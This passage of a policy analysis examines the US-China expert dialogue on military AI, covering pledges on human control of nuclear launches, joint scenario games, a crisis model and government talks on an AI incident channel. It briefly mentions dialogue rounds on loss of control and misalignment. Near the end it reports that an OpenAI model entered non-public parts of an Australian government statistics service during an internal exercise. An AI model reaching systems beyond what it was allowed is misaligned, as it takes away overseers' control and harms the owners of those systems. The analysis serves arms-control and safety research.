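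People connected with the dialogue differ in how much influence they claim for it. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl said that the teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and were proud that the presidents had then endorsed it, but he did not claim credit for the endorsement. Forrest said that the progress "came from" the glossary. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim, that five years of the dialogue's discussions laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

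Forrest's version is the least plausible, because Hass and Kahl reported the nuclear understanding in April 2024, more than four months before the glossaries came out. If the dialogue influenced the presidents, it more likely did so through the private discussions than through the published definitions.

The American government also had its own reasons and plan for such limits. In 2021, a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalled suggesting a commitment at the White House that year to Pentagon officials, who were puzzled and asked why anyone would do such a thing. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included the commitment, and Vaddi said Washington then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China.

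On 2 May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to make the same pledge, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Senior US and Chinese arms control officials had also met in Washington in November 2023, their first such meeting in nearly five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*.

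Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when it issued the 2022 review, and later led the American team. The idea may therefore have moved from the government into the dialogue, or the two could have developed it in parallel. Schneider said at the webinar that the dialogue's first scenarios already included AI and nuclear use.

Influence on Beijing is more plausible, because China's position had to change. When asked whether that position had moved, Sullivan replied that the presidents had reached no agreement at their previous summit, in November 2023, and now they had one. The Chinese team could reach officials, because the organisers sent reports to government departments. Its members could have explained why the American proposal was harmless, or which wording China could accept. But Sullivan declined to explain China's reasoning, and no Chinese official has publicly credited the dialogue.

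Better evidence would be a CISS memo from before the summit recommending the sentence, a Chinese negotiator's account of using the experts' work, or testimony from American negotiators that they learned from the dialogue what Beijing would accept. For now, it is reasonable to think that the dialogue helped a little, but saying it "laid the groundwork" overstates its role.

### The principle under Trump

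Sullivan said in Lima that the outgoing administration had no assurance that Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward. Two years later, Trump appears to have accepted a broader idea, though less formally.

At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). By November, Washington, Beijing and Moscow were negotiating an agreement on AI in the nuclear field, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post.

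Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI does not appear in the list of agreed points at the start of Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

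A separate understanding on AI emerged the next day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a second version of the agreement from the same interview, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

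The first version would cover every military decision, including a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile. That would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not ban them. The second version would allow such systems but doesn't specify which actions are "major". Either version would surely cover a nuclear launch, although Bessent's quoted words don't mention nuclear weapons.

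As reported, the new understanding goes well beyond Lima because it also covers conventional war. But the reports rest on one official's television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima sentence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Until the two governments publish a text, Lima remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons.

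The idea may still have better prospects than other kinds of nuclear diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone. One likely reason is that a pledge about who makes nuclear decisions doesn't require countries to give up warheads.

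### International law and human oversight

The other two principles cover many more weapons but are even less precise, and either military could accept both without cancelling any projects. Distinction and proportionality already bind both countries' armed forces, whether or not a weapon uses AI. Each government can decide for itself what counts as "appropriate" human oversight, and the two glossaries define human control differently.

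In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi replies that even a minimal principle without complete benchmarks can start work on international rules, and that major powers have a responsibility to begin. This is fair as long as somebody then develops the benchmarks. Sun offered a start in the Brookings paper by separating uses of AI. People would have to approve or supervise target identification in lethal operations, while some logistics and reconnaissance systems could eventually run without constant human control. "Appropriate" would then have a different meaning for each kind of system, and officials could debate those meanings in concrete terms.

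Agreement on general principles has not led the two governments to sign the same international declarations. At the White House briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had refused months earlier to endorse a text from a summit in Seoul that addressed AI in nuclear launches. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the next summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed the declaration, and neither the US nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

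The reasons Geopolitechs gives come from Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, so its account of American motives comes from a Chinese source. Jin wrote that Washington wants to keep its technological lead and its freedom to deploy new systems. According to Jin, China objected to vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would lock in Western dominance while China was still catching up. Jin also thought that both governments doubted whether anyone could verify such rules.

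The complaint about vagueness would also apply to the dialogue's own principles. But China did not reject those principles in A Coruña. Its chief delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that countries should obey international humanitarian law and keep weapon systems under human control at all times, and called for the UN to help write the rules.

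## Scenario exercises, proposals and the official talks

The agreed principles don't cover what either military should do when an AI system makes a mistake near the other's forces. The teams have worked on that question through scenario exercises and a paper on military crises. Since May 2026 the two governments have also taken up part of it.

### How the exercises work

Schneider, the Hoover Institution's wargaming specialist, described the exercises at Brookings' webinar in January 2025. They began as simple hypotheticals for the group to discuss. Experts in formal talks tend to follow a script, and Schneider hoped an invented event would draw them away from it. The scenarios have covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-made disinformation, whole military campaigns, and AI in nuclear use. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for the nuclear scenarios, but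 the group was able to discuss them.

The teams later moved on to games, which they play at in-person meetings. Americans and Chinese play on the same team in a simulated conventional war in which an AI system's mistake threatens to escalate the fighting. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. The two sides also take turns writing scenarios, which makes each side decide what worries it most. Schneider said the differences between their scenarios revealed a lot about where each side saw the biggest dangers.

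Players on mixed teams that represent neither country don't face the suspicion that a real incident would cause. If a real drone sank a patrol boat, both governments would know whose drone it was, and the one that lost the boat would suspect that the sinking was deliberate. The games are therefore more useful for finding dangers that both countries share than for predicting how either would behave. Schneider claimed only the first use, saying that the point was to understand the most dangerous futures and find ways to avoid them.

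Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, has played in the games. Lu learned that AI gives commanders better information faster but also creates uncertainty that can lead to escalation. Almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop, and Lu concluded that countries should hold back in developing and using military AI. These lessons are sensible, but people could reach them without a game. Schneider said the games also revealed disagreements and misperceptions, which would be more informative, but Schneider didn't name any.

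In their 2024 article for Brookings, Hass and Kahl promised to publish the glossary but not the scenarios. Outsiders know about the exercises mainly from the webinar and brief mentions in CISS's notices.

### Sisson's model of a crisis

The joint paper Brookings published in November 2025 is more detailed. It consists of signed sections, so the two teams did not have to agree on every sentence. Melanie Sisson of the American delegation wrote the main section, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian replied.

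Sisson is concerned about harm to civilians. Governments can try to make AI-related military crises less likely or limit the damage when one happens, which Sisson calls governance and preparedness, respectively. Each crisis has four phases. The example in the table is an armed surveillance drone that fires by mistake.

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A technical failure, or a government's provocative or dangerous use of an AI system | Glare from the sea distorts the drone's camera image, and its software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat |
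| Action | The AI-enabled system does something that other countries can see | The drone fires at the boat |
| Effect | People, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment suffer harm | Six fishermen die |
| Response | The harmed country limits the damage, confronts the other military or retaliates | The fishermen's government sends jets to shoot down the drone |

The response can start a second crisis, with more weapons involved, if an AI-assisted air-defence system on the other side mistakes the jets for an attack on a nearby base.

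Sisson distinguishes three kinds of technical failure: errors that people can identify, errors they can't (because the model is a black box or is malicious), and natural distortion of a signal, like the glare. Governments can also start a crisis by disrupting or destroying something, whether on purpose, by accident or through an unauthorised act.

The fishermen's government sees only the drone's attack and can't tell whether a fault or an order caused it. The drone's owner can call to say that it malfunctioned, but a government that had ordered the strike would say the same. In reply, Sun proposes a partial solution in which militaries would keep detailed logs of AI errors and crisis channels would include technical checks to help separate failures from hostile acts. To calm a crisis, though, a military would have to release its logs within hours and prove that it hadn't edited them. The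 logs might also reveal how the drone finds its targets.

### Deciding what to govern first

Governments can't regulate every possible cause at once, so Sisson suggests three ways to rank them. The most familiar is by risk, defined as probability multiplied by seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

Suppose surveillance drones have a one in ten chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, so the expected toll is one death a year. A false alarm in a missile-warning system might kill 100 million people, but nobody knows how likely that is. If the chance is one in a million each year, the expected toll is 100 deaths and warning systems should rank first. If it is one in a billion, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths and drones should rank first.

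The second method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. It doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it misses scenarios that nobody has thought of. The count also depends on whether people treat similar accidents as one scenario or several. The third method is based on how soon a technology will be ready for military use. Sun considers this the most practical, but warns that it could overlook an immature technology that advances suddenly. Sun would start with technologies close to deployment and keep watching the rest.

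Sisson sees no reason to trust any of the three more than the others and doesn't rank any actual systems. Sisson defends the simple model by arguing that discussions of military AI tend to be either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to guide them, and that the model gives both sides something to work with. That is fair, but two teams that had worked on scenarios for years could have ranked half a dozen cases to show that the method works.

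### The replies and Kahl's proposals

Kahl's main objection is that even an agreed ranking would be hard to enforce. Military AI is hard to spot from outside, and software with military uses, such as hacking tools, also sits in civilian networks. Inspectors would need so much access that either side might fear spying. Kahl therefore proposes measures that would be useful even without full verification. The last column of the table below applies his point about visibility to each measure.

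| Proposal | What the two countries would do | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident taxonomy | Agree on a list of failures and incidents, sorted by risk, number of scenarios and time | Nothing to check |
| Definitions of dangerous actions | Agree on what counts as deliberate or accidental disruption and destruction | Nothing to check |
| Exchange on testing | Share testing principles and documents, but not code | What the documents say, but not whether the military follows them |
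| Notice of exercises | Announce peacetime exercises with AI, such as drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards | Whether a large exercise took place, but hardly how much AI it used |
| Incident procedure | Communicate in a standard way when an AI system causes unintended effects | That a message arrived, but not that it is true |
| Protected channels | Never fake each other's official messages with AI, and agree on ways to verify text and voices | Whether a message is genuine |
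| Human authorisation | Have a person approve any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as air intercepts | Almost nothing |

Kahl also proposes the pledge on nuclear command systems described earlier. The protected channels look the most practical, because each side can test them and both would lose if the channels failed. A faked call from a Chinese admiral could be as dangerous as a misfiring drone and would be much cheaper to produce.

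The human authorisation pledge is the hardest to check but has the clearest wording, because it requires "affirmative" approval. This makes it more precise than the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026, according to Lawder and Chiacu. Kahl limits the pledge to peacetime and routine encounters, which makes it easier to accept, but the two navies would probably still need an exception for ships' automatic defences.

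Sun wants the major powers to go further and put some military uses of AI entirely off limits. Sun also suggests they notify each other before deploying new systems, report after operations and run joint crisis simulations. The simulations could focus on accidents at land borders or in contested waters. The teams have already tried a similar exercise without naming countries, but officers who may face each other at sea would learn more from a scenario set there.

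Xiao starts from the political relationship between the US and China. US export controls are, in Xiao's view, an example of a "security dilemma", a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950 for situations in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Washington calls the controls protection, while China sees them as an attempt to hold back its development. Xiao considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward, and thinks an academic discussion about ranking risks would be a good place to start.

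In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman disagreed about trust, saying that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments don't trust each other on these issues. Kahl's comparison with the Cold War supports him, since Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals while remaining enemies. However, nobody can count AI models the way Washington and Moscow could count missiles. Without trust, the United States and China will probably have to start with measures that are easy to adopt and do little harm if the other side cheats.

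### Risk tiers, loss of control and misuse

The latest rounds have moved towards dangers that don't depend on a clash between the two militaries. According to CISS, the Dubai round in November 2025 focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers so that the worst come first. The experts also ran two scenario exercises, one on non-state actors and the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently. At the Munich round three months later, the experts continued with these subjects and, according to CISS, also discussed biological security and ways to prevent misalignment.

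Neither notice lists the tiers or explains who would assign risks to them. Sisson's paper, from the same month as the Dubai round, is the closest public guide to what the experts may have discussed.

The teams took up loss of control despite disagreeing about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, might arrive. At the Brookings webinar, Hass said the Chinese members had seemed more sceptical about AGI. Lu doubted that the current technical path would lead to it, while Xiao said that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves. Schneider thought the label mattered less than what leaders believe, because a leader who thinks a system is that capable may let it make strategic decisions, even if the belief is wrong.

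Like Schneider's scenarios, misuse by terrorists or criminals is an attractive subject because neither government is the culprit. But it is not entirely neutral. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that nearly all of China's models are open, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. Any serious plan to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would have to address this, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attack on its AI industry.

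### What governments took up

Hass and Kahl's 2024 agenda for officials covered military escalation, AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. They asked how governments should trace and label deepfakes, and which channels to use when a fake made in one country spreads in the other.

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor result of the 2024 Geneva meeting on the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" in the 2026 Brookings podcast and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

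Talks resumed under Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an official dialogue, which Bessent said would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the New York round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel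 for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

| Hass and Kahl's 2024 agenda | Official talks so far |
|---|---|
| Military escalation and human oversight | A subject in Geneva; faster work on military crisis communications (September 2026); an understanding on human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) |
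| Attacks on critical infrastructure | No separate item in Xinhua's summary, but the incident channel could cover an AI-assisted attack |
| Dangerous pathogens | No separate item in Xinhua's summary, but Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors could cover them |
| Deepfakes | No mention in Xinhua's summary |

Officials have also added a subject that wasn't on the 2024 list, the testing of advanced models. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

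China calls the two governments' dialogue an AI dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The difference could affect which incidents the dialogue covers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel as one for serious incidents involving "SI models". A drone with ordinary image-recognition software might therefore fall outside it, even if the drone had killed six fishermen.

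EconoTimes also found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next session, due that month, and it is unclear whether it took place. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

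### How ambitious should the talks be?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to stay narrow and technical. Specialists would regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks. Each side would adopt safeguards because it found them useful, not in return for concessions. Export controls, restrictions on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts.

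Others want more. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire wants safety agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation, among other things.

The narrow approach has a practical advantage, because exchanging methods doesn't require the verification that Kahl considers so difficult. But sharing tests for chatbots would do little about the drone and the fishing boat, which call for a procedure that both militaries have agreed on and practised. The narrow approach may also be hard to maintain within trade talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed out of the New York discussion. They were still in dispute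 when the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Hass and Edelman argued in July 2026 that the unofficial dialogue still has a role alongside official talks. Edelman conceded that unofficial experts can't claim better access than officials, but hoped they could contribute better ideas. Hass concluded from the Geneva talks that officials must agree on the agenda and expectations before they meet. The unofficial dialogue had been running for more than four years by the time of the Geneva talks, but its experts couldn't choose the official delegations or settle their agenda.

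Kahl proposed a standard procedure for AI incidents ten months before the presidents agreed on a channel. The resemblance is encouraging but is weak evidence of influence, since crisis hotlines date back to the Cold War and Kahl had military systems in mind. The experts could still help define the missing threshold for sending an alert. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The teams could use that case as their next scenario, supposing that the service was Chinese, and discuss whether Washington would have to send an alert and how Beijing would know that it wasn't an attack.
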